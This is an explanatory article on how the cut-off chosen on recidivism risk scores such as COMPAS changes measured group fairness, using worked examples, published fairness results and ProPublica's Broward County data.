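# How the Choice of Cut-off on a Recidivism Risk Score Changes Measured Fairness

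## Risk scores, cut-offs and measures of group fairness

A recidivism risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of committing another offence. In the United States, judges, jailers, prison staff and probation officers consult these scores when they decide whom to release before trial, what sentence to impose, how closely to supervise someone, or who gets a place on a treatment programme. To use a score in these decisions, someone has to choose a cut-off (also called a "threshold" or "cut point"), and the tool flags everyone who scores at or above it as likely to reoffend. Moving the cut-off changes how accurate the tool looks and how evenly its mistakes fall on different groups.

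Much of the research on risk scores and group fairness uses one tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998, according to its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012).

### What COMPAS measures and who uses it

COMPAS has two main risk scales. The general recidivism scale is meant to predict any new offence, and the violent recidivism scale is meant to predict crimes such as murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. COMPAS also has a pretrial scale and many "needs" scales. Staff use the needs scales, which cover problems like substance abuse and unstable housing, to plan treatment.

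Each recidivism scale is a linear equation that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In the 2012 guide, the general scale draws on 25 items and the violent scale on 28. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) lists the violent scale's five inputs as history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. COMPAS risk scores combine facts about a person's past, such as criminal record, with circumstances that can change, such as work, housing and drug use. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights.

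Agencies have used the scores at almost every stage of a criminal case. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. A Wisconsin court had a COMPAS assessment that classified Eric Loomis as high-risk when it sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the company would not disclose how it computed the score. The state supreme court rejected the challenge and explained that judges should weigh the score with all the other evidence (Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor, 2022, *Algorithmic fairness through group parities?*). Michigan had its own guidance on the tool for presentence reports, the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017).

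COMPAS is still in use. Wisconsin staff completed 29,181 assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report*. The resulting risk levels guide programme placement in prison, and supervision levels and responses to violations outside prison. California's prisons use the tool more narrowly. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the corrections department describes COMPAS as a needs assessment for choosing rehabilitative programmes, and names the California Static Risk Assessment as its primary predictor of risk. A year earlier, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the state had reported no high-risk systems, although its prisons had been using COMPAS for at least a decade. The New Mexico jail in Severson's draft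 study (January 2026) uses COMPAS to assign security levels, and Severson tests it against misconduct inside the jail, not against reoffending. Welch's *Risk Assessment Study* (2025), a report for Nebraska's prison department, describes COMPAS as widely used in probation, parole and sentencing, though Nebraska uses other tools.

None of these documents covers bail decisions in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS scores that researchers have reanalysed most. Those scores are good evidence about how cut-offs behave, but they date from 2013 and 2014, so they are much weaker evidence about how COMPAS performs now.

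### From questionnaire to decision

Suppose a jail officer assesses a man on booking. The equation turns his answers and criminal record into a raw score. On the general scale, raw scores in Northpointe's norming sample of 7,381 people ranged from −2.84 to 1.87. Such numbers would mean little to a judge, so the software converts the raw score into a decile score from 1 to 10, according to which tenth of a reference population, the norm group, it falls in. A decile score of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group looks less risky than this man and about 60% looks more risky. The decile score then determines the risk band, which is low for 1 to 4, medium for 5 to 7 and high for 8 to 10.

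In the 2012 composite norm group, the boundary between deciles 4 and 5 on the general scale was a raw score of −0.40. A man scoring −0.45 would therefore be rated low risk and a man scoring −0.35 medium risk, although the two scores are nearly indistinguishable on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.77.

People make choices at several points in this process. Northpointe's developers set the weights, and the agency's leadership selects the norm group. The 2012 version has eight norm groups: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite, each for men and for women. The same raw score can fall in a different decile depending on the group. Wisconsin had compared everyone with the composite group until a draft paper, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, reopened the question of which group to use for its prison and community assessments.

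The arithmetic does not require the "high" band to start at 8. Northpointe's top label on the substance abuse scale starts at decile 5, and Severson notes that the cut-offs for the risk bands can vary between jurisdictions.

The final choice is what to do with the people in each band, and practice varies widely. California staff may override a COMPAS result that seems wrong for a particular person. On the state's other tool, which runs from 1 to 5, prisoners who score 5 cannot enter the community reentry programmes. A flag can also make someone eligible for help. One Wisconsin reentry programme for people with serious mental illness accepts only candidates with a medium or high COMPAS risk level. Wrongly flagging someone there uses up a programme place, which is a smaller harm than the detention that could follow from the same mistake at a bail hearing.

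Lagioia and colleagues divide the process into scoring, classifying and deciding. A score is a factual estimate that can be right or wrong, whereas classification uses a cut-off to trigger action, and where the cut-off should be depends on how serious each kind of error is. In their examples, a hospital sends every patient with more than a 20% chance of a disease for tests because a missed case is so serious, and a card company waits for an 85% chance of fraud before blocking a card because it does not want to lose honest customers.

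### Ranks and probabilities

The hospital and the card company both use probability cut-offs, which fix a level of risk. The COMPAS bands are set by decile cut-offs, which fix a rank in the norm group but not the level of risk at that rank. Northpointe writes in its guide that decile scores "can only be interpreted in a relative sense". If the norm group for the violent scale happened to consist of very violent offenders, a low decile would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

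The two kinds of cut-off also respond differently to changes in rearrest rates. If rearrest rates halved across the country while defendants' answers to the questionnaire stayed the same, a cut-off at decile 5 would still flag the same people, even though their risk had halved. A cut-off at a 50% chance of rearrest would flag fewer people once the estimates were updated. To translate a decile into a probability, an agency has to follow up the people it scored in its own population and count how many were rearrested.

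### The Broward County data

The investigative newsroom ProPublica did such a count for Broward County, in work that set off a dispute in 2016 over racial bias. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 2016. After they dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 people remained. (*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reexamined how they had built the file, which contains errors.)

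"Reoffending" in these data means a recorded new arrest or charge within two years for a crime committed after the one that led to the assessment. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. Someone who committed a new crime but was never caught counts as a non-reoffender, and an innocent person who was arrested counts as a reoffender.

The base rate, the share of a group recorded as reoffending within the follow-up period, was 0.45 for the whole file. The sheriff classified 3,696 of the defendants as Black and 2,454 as white, and the base rates for these groups were 0.51 and 0.39. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) uses the same two base rates.

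The Broward defendants were not spread evenly across the ten decile scores. In *Predicting Crime*, a worked replication of ProPublica's results, 1,440 of the 7,214 people (20%) have a score of 1 and only 383 (5%) have a score of 10. A population resembling the norm group would have 10% at each score. A cut-off at 5 would therefore flag 60% of such a population, but it flags 46% of the people in the Broward file. During follow-up, 61% of those with a score of 5 or more had a new arrest, compared with 31% of those with a score of 4 or less.

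ProPublica chose 5 as its main cut-off, on the ground that Northpointe's guide describes medium and high scores as drawing more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. (*Predicting Crime* calls this a threshold of 4, naming the highest score that escapes the flag. The people flagged are the same.)

### The measures, on 100 invented people

Take 100 people in two groups of 50. To keep the arithmetic short, everyone has a score of 3, 6 or 9.

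| Score | Group A | Reoffended | Group B | Reoffended | Everyone | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 9 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 7 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 26 | 50 | 14 | 100 | 40 |

The base rate is 0.40 overall, 0.52 in group A and 0.28 in group B. The cut-off does not affect these figures, but it does affect the measures in the next table. A cut-off of 5 flags everyone who scored 6 or 9, and a cut-off of 8 flags only those who scored 9.

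| Measure | Definition | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people, as a share of everyone | 60/100 = 0.60 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | Flagged non-reoffenders, as a share of all non-reoffenders | 24/60 = 0.40 | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| False negative rate | Unflagged reoffenders, as a share of all reoffenders | 4/40 = 0.10 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged reoffenders, as a share of all flagged people | 36/60 = 0.60 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
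| Negative predictive value | Unflagged non-reoffenders, as a share of all unflagged people | 36/40 = 0.90 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Accuracy | Flagged reoffenders plus unflagged non-reoffenders, as a share of everyone | 72/100 = 0.72 | 76/100 = 0.76 |

Raising the cut-off removes the flag from the 20 people who scored 6. Twelve of them did not reoffend, so the false positive rate halves. The other eight did, so the false negative rate triples. Some authors instead report the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate and here falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Accuracy rises slightly, but only because non-reoffenders outnumber reoffenders among the 20.

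Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that turn out wrong. Both start from the same people and divide by different totals. At cut-off 8, the 12 people wrongly flagged make up 20% of all non-reoffenders but 30% of all flagged people. (At cut-off 5 both totals happen to be 60, so the two figures coincide.)

The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. The 40 reoffenders and 60 non-reoffenders make 2,400 pairs. The reoffender scores higher in 1,632 of them and ties in 576, which gives (1,632 + 288)/2,400, or 0.80. Chance-level prediction gives an AUC of 0.50. In the seven studies in Northpointe's guide, the COMPAS risk scales had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 for various outcomes, and the guide classes anything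 from 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate.

Group fairness measures compare such figures between groups. Calibration is the one that uses the scores directly, and it requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova writes this as P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s, where Y = 1 means that the person reoffended, S is the score, and R is the group. The invented scores are calibrated, because in both groups 10% of those with a 3 reoffended, 40% of those with a 6 and 70% of those with a 9.

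The other group measures depend on the cut-off:

| Measure | A, cut-off 5 | B, cut-off 5 | A, cut-off 8 | B, cut-off 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| False negative rate | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictive parity means that groups have equal positive predictive values at a given cut-off. The invented tool meets this condition at a cut-off of 8 but not at 5, although nobody's score changes. This is because the flagged people in each group have a different mix of scores. At a cut-off of 5, three quarters of the flagged people in group A scored 9, compared with half in group B. Chouldechova's 2016 paper treats equal positive predictive values as a consequence of calibration, but this does not follow when there are more than two possible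 scores.

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at a given cut-off. The invented tool is perfectly calibrated but does not meet this requirement at either cut-off.

How unequal the groups' false positive rates are depends on whether one measures the gap (one rate minus the other) or the ratio (one rate divided by the other). Raising the cut-off from 5 to 8 shrinks the gap from 0.38 to 0.29 but increases the ratio from 2.5 to 4.5. An auditor would therefore call cut-off 8 fairer than cut-off 5 when using the gap, but less fair when using the ratio.

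## The mathematics of why group gaps change with the cut-off

With many risk scores, as with the invented tool, the gap shrinks while the ratio grows. The reasons are easier to see when the score is itself a probability. Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and exactly 20%, 50% and 80% of the people with those scores reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The tool is then perfectly calibrated, and the groups differ only in how many of their 100 members have each score.

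| Score | Group A | Reoffended | Group B | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 100 | 38 |

The base rates are 0.56 and 0.38, a gap of 0.18. An agency using this tool has four options: flag everyone, flag people who score 0.5 or higher, flag only those who score 0.8, or flag no one. Each cell below gives group A's figure, then group B's.

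| Measure | Flag everyone | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.56, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.80 | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | undefined | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.62 |
| False positive rate | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.18, 0.03 | 0, 0 |
| False negative rate | 0, 0 | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.43, 0.79 | 1.00, 1.00 |

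### Why calibration does not guarantee predictive parity

When a score is a calibrated probability, a group's positive predictive value is the average score of its flagged members. At a cut-off of 0.5, the mix of scores among flagged people differs between the two groups, so the averages are 0.65 and 0.56. At a cut-off of 0.8, all flagged people have the same score, so the two averages must be equal.

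Similarly, the negative predictive value is one minus the average score of the people not flagged. It is equal across groups at a cut-off of 0.5, where everyone not flagged scored 0.2, but differs at 0.8. Although the tool is perfectly calibrated, no cut-off on this scale makes both the positive and negative predictive values equal across groups.

In a February 2017 revision, Chouldechova dropped the 2016 claim that calibration guarantees predictive parity. The correction matters to any agency that reports only "low" and "high". Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that those two labels are calibrated only if both predictive values are equal across groups, and that applying a cut-off to a calibrated score with many values does not generally make them equal.

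### What happens at the two ends of the scale

If the agency flags everyone, the false positive rate is 1 and the false negative rate is 0 in every group, because all non-reoffenders are flagged and no reoffenders are missed. If it flags no one, the false positive rate is 0 and the false negative rate is 1. In both cases error rates are equal across groups, so the tool satisfies equalised odds even though it classifies everyone the same way.

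The predictive values behave differently at the extreme cut-offs. When everyone is flagged, the flagged people are the whole group, so each group's positive predictive value equals its base rate and the gap between the groups is the base-rate gap, 0.18. When almost no one is flagged, the unflagged people are nearly the whole group, so each group's negative predictive value approaches one minus its base rate. That gap also approaches 0.18, but group B has the higher value.

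Each time the cut-off rises, the false positive gap changes by the difference between the shares of each group's non-reoffenders who lose their flag. Raising the cut-off from the point where everyone is flagged to 0.5 removes the flag from 16 of group A's 44 non-reoffenders (36%) and 40 of group B's 62 (65%), which opens a gap of 0.28. Raising it to 0.8 removes the flag from another 45% of group A's non-reoffenders and 32% of group B's, which narrows the gap to 0.15. The gap therefore grows while a larger share of group B's non-reoffenders lose their flag, and shrinks once the larger share is in group A.

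The false negative gap follows the same rule, but it is calculated among reoffenders, whose scores tend to be higher. It rises from 0 to 0.19 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.36 at 0.8, then falls back to 0. An agency that moved its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 to narrow the false positive gap would nearly double the false negative gap.

### Chouldechova's identity

The measures at any one cut-off are tied together by counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Those people make up a fraction PPV (the positive predictive value) of everyone with a flag. For each flagged reoffender there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged non-reoffenders. Multiply, then divide by the (1 − p)N non-reoffenders in the group, and the result is the false positive rate:

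FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A at a cut-off of 0.8, this gives 1.27 × 0.25 × 0.57, or 0.18, as in the table.

Chouldechova uses the identity to show that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool never flags a non-reoffender and both rates are zero.

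The identity also splits the disparity into factors. At a cut-off of 0.8, the false positive rate in group A is 5.6 times the rate in group B. The base rates account for a factor of 2.1, the ratio of the two p/(1 − p) terms. The remaining factor of 2.7 arises because the tool flags 57% of group A's reoffenders and only 21% of group B's. With Broward County's base rates of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants, the base-rate factor is about 1.6. If a cut-off there gave both groups equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, Black non-reoffenders would be about 1.6 times as likely as white non-reoffenders to be flagged.

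The equation holds at every cut-off that flags at least one reoffender, but it implies unequal error rates only where the positive predictive values are equal. Where those values differ, the error rates can be equal. The size of any imbalance, and whether it falls on the false positives, the false negatives or both, depend on where on the scale the agency puts its cut-off, and the equation alone does not determine them.

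### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not involve a cut-off at all. They ask when a score can meet three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
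- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

This definition of calibration requires more than equal reoffending rates across groups at each score, because the score must also equal that rate. COMPAS deciles would not meet this definition unless someone replaced each decile number with the reoffending rate observed in that decile.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. When a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. Write x for the average score of non-reoffenders and y for that of reoffenders. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to

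x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the left side is undefined. In the three-value example, non-reoffenders average 0.45 in group A and 0.32 in group B, and reoffenders average 0.65 and 0.48.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This applies to scores produced by any method, including a panel of human assessors. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions together but do not guarantee it. The proof of this possibility gives everyone the same score, which is of no use to a judge.

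The theorem has a looser hold on any single cut-off than people often assume. The average score of a group's non-reoffenders equals its false positive rate averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. Unequal averages therefore mean that the false positive rates differ somewhere on the scale, though not necessarily at the cut-off in use. A calibrated tool can even satisfy equalised odds at one useful cut-off. Consider two more invented groups of 90:

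| Group | Score | People | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2/3 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 1/3 | 45 | 15 |
| D | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

The two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.33. A cut-off of 0.5 flags a third of the non-reoffenders and two thirds of the reoffenders in each group, so the false positive and false negative rates are the same across groups. The positive predictive values differ (0.67 and 0.50), as Chouldechova's identity requires when the base rates differ. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 reduces group D's false positive rate to zero but leaves group C's at a third.

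This works only because the two groups' scores alternate along the scale. In the three-value example, the ratio of people in group A to people in group B instead rises steadily with the score, from 0.4 at a score of 0.2 to 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. When the ratio rises this way and the score is calibrated, group A has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate at every cut-off except those that flag everyone or no one. An agency can then use the cut-off to change the size of the disparity but not to remove it.

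### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that the impossibility results reveal a deep conflict, because they think error rates are poor measures of fairness. Their argument rests on a problem that economists call infra-marginality. Whether an agency holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people whose risk is close to the cut-off, but error rates also include people whose risk is far from it. Two groups can therefore face the same standard and have different error rates solely because their distributions of risk differ.

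Unequal base rates guarantee different distributions, since a group's base rate is the average of its members' risks. But the shape of the distribution matters even when base rates are equal. In a hypothetical group E, nobody scores 0.2, 80 people score 0.5 and 20 score 0.8. Its base rate is 0.56, the same as group A's, and its scores are just as well calibrated. At a cut-off of 0.8, group E's false positive rate is 0.09, half of group A's 0.18. At a cut-off of 0.5, group E's rate is 1.00 and group A's is 0.64. The tool could therefore appear to treat either group worse, depending on the cut-off.

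This makes error rates hard to interpret as evidence of discrimination. A high false positive rate in one group may mean that officials are applying a lower cut-off to it, or only that its base rate is higher. A low positive predictive value could likewise reflect a lower cut-off or a lower base rate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a hypothetical case in which prosecutors begin to pursue low-level drug offences that mostly involve Black people, and courts release the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although no one who was already being detained is better off. In the three-value example, adding 20 people with a score of 0.2 to group A adds 16 non-reoffenders. The false positive rate at a cut-off of 0.8 falls from 0.18 to 0.13, even though the same 40 people are flagged.

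Corbett-Davies and Goel also tested the point on the Broward data with their own statistical model, which predicted arrests for violent offences. 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. The model ranked the two groups about equally well (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75), yet at a cut-off of 25% risk the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into ever larger pools and giving everyone in a pool its average risk. The false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the Black defendants above the cut-off were there mostly by bad luck, not because they were the riskiest.

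In the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that the conflict is close to universal. When people agree on the costs and benefits of a decision, and each decision affects only the person concerned, the best policy is a single cut-off on risk. They show that this policy violates the equal-error-rate requirements for all but a negligible set of possible risk distributions.

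Infra-marginality explains why more non-reoffenders are flagged in the higher-scoring group, but the flags still have consequences for them. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the appeal of balance by noting that these people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The infra-marginality argument also assumes that the scores track real risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor crimes. If so, part of the difference between two groups' risk distributions may reflect policing, and a tool could be calibrated to arrests while overstating one group's actual offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard violent arrests as less prone to this problem, which is one reason for using them in the Broward test.

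### Gaps and ratios as flagging becomes rarer

Gaps and ratios often move in opposite directions, and the contradiction is sharper when the false negatives are included:

| Comparison | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive gap (A minus B) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| False positive ratio (A over B) | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| False negative gap (B minus A) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| False negative ratio (B over A) | 3.7 | 1.8 |

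By the gaps, raising the cut-off helps with false positives and hurts with false negatives. By the ratios it does the reverse.

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has written about this pattern since 1987, mostly in connection with health, lending and school discipline. He argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to grow, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to move closer to one. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates this with a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The ratio of failure rates is 1.85 and the ratio of pass rates is 1.27. If the pass mark is lowered until only 5% of the advantaged group fails, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail, assuming scores follow normal distributions. The failure ratio then rises to 2.60 and the pass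 ratio falls to 1.09.

A high cut-off on a risk score makes flagging rare in the same way. In the three-value example, a cut-off of 0.5 flags people who scored 0.5, a score equally common in both groups, and people who scored 0.8, which is four times as common in group A. The selection rates are 0.80 and 0.50, a ratio of 1.6. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the score that is equally common in both groups and leaves only the one that is more common in group A, so the ratio rises to 4. Meanwhile, more people in both groups go unflagged. As both unflagged shares approach 100%, the ratio between them approaches one. In this example, it falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

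The percentage-point gap changes less regularly and can rise and then fall as the standard is relaxed. Scanlan describes four hypothetical employers who choose from two groups of applicants whose average qualifications differ by half a standard deviation. The strictest hires 20% of the advantaged group and 9% of the disadvantaged group, and the most lenient hires 80% and 63%. From strictest to most lenient, the gaps are 11, 17, 19 and 17 percentage points. The strictest employer appears most biased when hiring ratios are compared, and the most lenient appears most biased when rejection ratios are compared, although the employers differ only in their hiring standard. Scanlan proposes using each pair of rates to estimate the distance between the underlying distributions. This requires an assumption about their shape, and he usually assumes that they are normal.

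The pattern is a tendency, and Scanlan acknowledges exceptions. In *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) show that it must hold if the number of people in one group relative to the other never falls as scores rise. The three-value example meets this condition, as do two normal distributions with different averages and the same spread. A small difference in spread can be enough to violate it. Normal distributions with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 fail because the more spread-out group eventually overtakes the other at the top of the scale. Some distributions with heavy tails also fail. The pattern can still hold over the range that matters in practice, as it does for Black and white students' scores between 400 and 700 on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

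A stricter cut-off can make two groups look more similar. Suppose group A has 20, 60 and 20 people at scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and group B has 50, 30 and 20. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the ratio of selection rates from 1.6 to 1, and the ratio of false positive rates from 2.1 to 1.2. Both ratios fall because the groups differ in the middle of the scale but have the same number of people at the top.

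Thomas and Hettmansperger criticise Scanlan for applying the rule to arrests in Ferguson, Missouri, and to school discipline without evidence that a single score with a cut-off produced those outcomes. This objection is weak for a risk tool, because the tool produces a score, someone sets the cut-off, and a researcher can count each group's members at every score instead of assuming a distribution.

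The gap and the ratio measure different things, and neither is the correct measure in general. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy under which everyone flagged receives a harsher penalty and everyone else a lighter one. The average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in the worse-off group, compared with those in the other group, is the false positive gap multiplied by the difference between the penalties. If the harsher penalty is 12 months longer, non-reoffenders in group A serve 3.4 months more on average than those in group B at a cut-off of 0.5, and 1.8 months more at 0.8. If the lighter penalty is no custody, the ratio gives their relative chance of being locked up, which is 1.8 times as high for group A at the lower cut-off and 5.6 times as high at the higher one. Raising the cut-off therefore reduces the total burden on group A's non-reoffenders but increases their share of the burden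 that remains.

### The margin complement

All these comparisons turn a range of scores into a yes or a no, and that step can create a disparity almost by itself. Suppose the tool in the three-value example used only group membership. Everyone in group A would score 0.56, and everyone in group B would score 0.38. The scores would still be calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag all of group A and none of group B.

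Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a more extreme case. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It uses these records to build a tool that gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51, and it hires anyone who scores at least 0.5. The company now hires every man and no women, so a gap of 2 percentage points has become a gap of 100.

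To measure the contribution of the cut-off, Plecko and Bareinboim define a person's margin complement as the decision minus the score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the score, t is the cut-off, and the decision 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if it does not. The margin complement is the decision minus the score. Each man scores 0.51 and reaches the cut-off, so his margin complement is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Each woman scores 0.49 and falls below the cut-off, so hers is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The gap in decisions between men and women is 1, which is the gap in average scores (0.02) plus the gap in average margin complements (0.98).

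The same sum applies to the three-value example. At a cut-off of 0.5, the gap in selection rates is 0.30, of which 0.18 comes from the scores and 0.12 from the cut-off. Plecko and Bareinboim call this added difference bias amplification. A cut-off can also offset a difference in the scores, which they call bias amelioration. If everyone is flagged, the cut-off contributes −0.18 and the gap is zero.

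This approach differs from the infra-marginality argument on whether amplification is unfair. On Corbett-Davies and Goel's view, the company would be applying one standard to everyone if 0.49 and 0.51 really were the best available estimates and 0.5 the right cut-off. Plecko and Bareinboim reply, in effect, that an existing difference does not automatically justify the larger one that rounding produces. They propose that regulators decide explicitly whether a cut-off may amplify a difference. What they call weak business necessity allows a legitimate difference in outcomes to carry over into the decisions, but does not allow the cut-off to enlarge it. Strong business necessity allows both. The gap in the hiring example is so large because the tool cannot distinguish one woman from another, so better information about individuals would reduce the amplification without any change to the cut-off.

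Plecko and Bareinboim then divide the gap in decisions by causal route. A direct effect runs from race to the decision. An indirect effect passes through things that race may influence, such as a criminal record. A spurious effect comes from factors associated with race but not caused by it. They estimate how much of the gap along each route the outcome itself accounts for and how much the cut-off adds.

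Their preprint applies this to the Broward data with a cut-off at a 50% chance of reoffending, comparing white defendants with all others. They treat age and sex as the associated factors, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as the variables through which race has indirect effects. They found no statistically significant direct effect of race on reoffending, but a significant direct effect on the COMPAS predictions. The indirect effect was smaller in the predictions than in the outcomes, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly between the two. The cut-off contributed markedly to the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and a small minority of defendants drove the direct effect.

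These results depend on a causal diagram that the data cannot confirm. The diagram assumes that race does not influence the background factors and that no unmeasured common cause distorts the relationships between the variables. Equating differences in the scores with differences in the outcomes also requires the scores to be the best possible predictions from the variables in the model, which COMPAS scores are not. The "direct" effect needs particular caution because COMPAS also uses circumstances such as work, housing and drug use, which the diagram leaves out. An effect that runs through someone's job or home would therefore appear as a direct effect of race. Plecko and Bareinboim kept the definition, the hiring example and the causal assumptions when they published the paper later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In that version, they acknowledge that the assumptions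 may be a limitation and suggest that researchers who doubt them could estimate a range for each effect instead of a single figure.

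## The Broward County data at every cut-off

ProPublica's best-known findings about COMPAS all use one cut-off, a decile score of 5. Much of the later argument was about whether 5 was a reasonable choice. The Broward data are detailed enough to calculate the results at every other cut-off.

### The 2016 dispute

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. They reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and that it more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. Both statements rest on these counts from ProPublica's methods article:

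| | Flagged (5 to 10) | Not flagged (1 to 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, reoffended | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, did not reoffend | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

The false positive rate is 44.8% (805/1,795) for Black defendants and 23.5% (349/1,488) for white defendants. The first figure is often quoted as 44.9% because ProPublica printed 44.85. The false negative rate is 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

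Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the comparison should start with the people who were flagged. Among them, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended, so a flag indicated roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether that person will reoffend, and the company said the error rates were of "no practical use" to someone working in a criminal justice agency. It attributed the difference in error rates to the two groups' different distributions of scores.

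Northpointe also objected to the cut-off. ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands into one category, "higher risk". Northpointe said that this inflated both the false positive rate and the share of flags that were wrong.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, made a similar complaint in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They wrote that ProPublica had forced a yes-or-no prediction on a tool designed to sort people into three levels of probability. They argued that anyone who merges the medium level with the high one should also run the analysis with medium merged into low, to see whether the results change.

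ProPublica's methods article also reports results for flagging only people in the high band. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. In its technical reply to Northpointe that July, ProPublica used this result to reject the charge that it had inflated the disparity. It said the disparity became "starker" at the higher cut-off, because Black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white non-reoffenders to be flagged.

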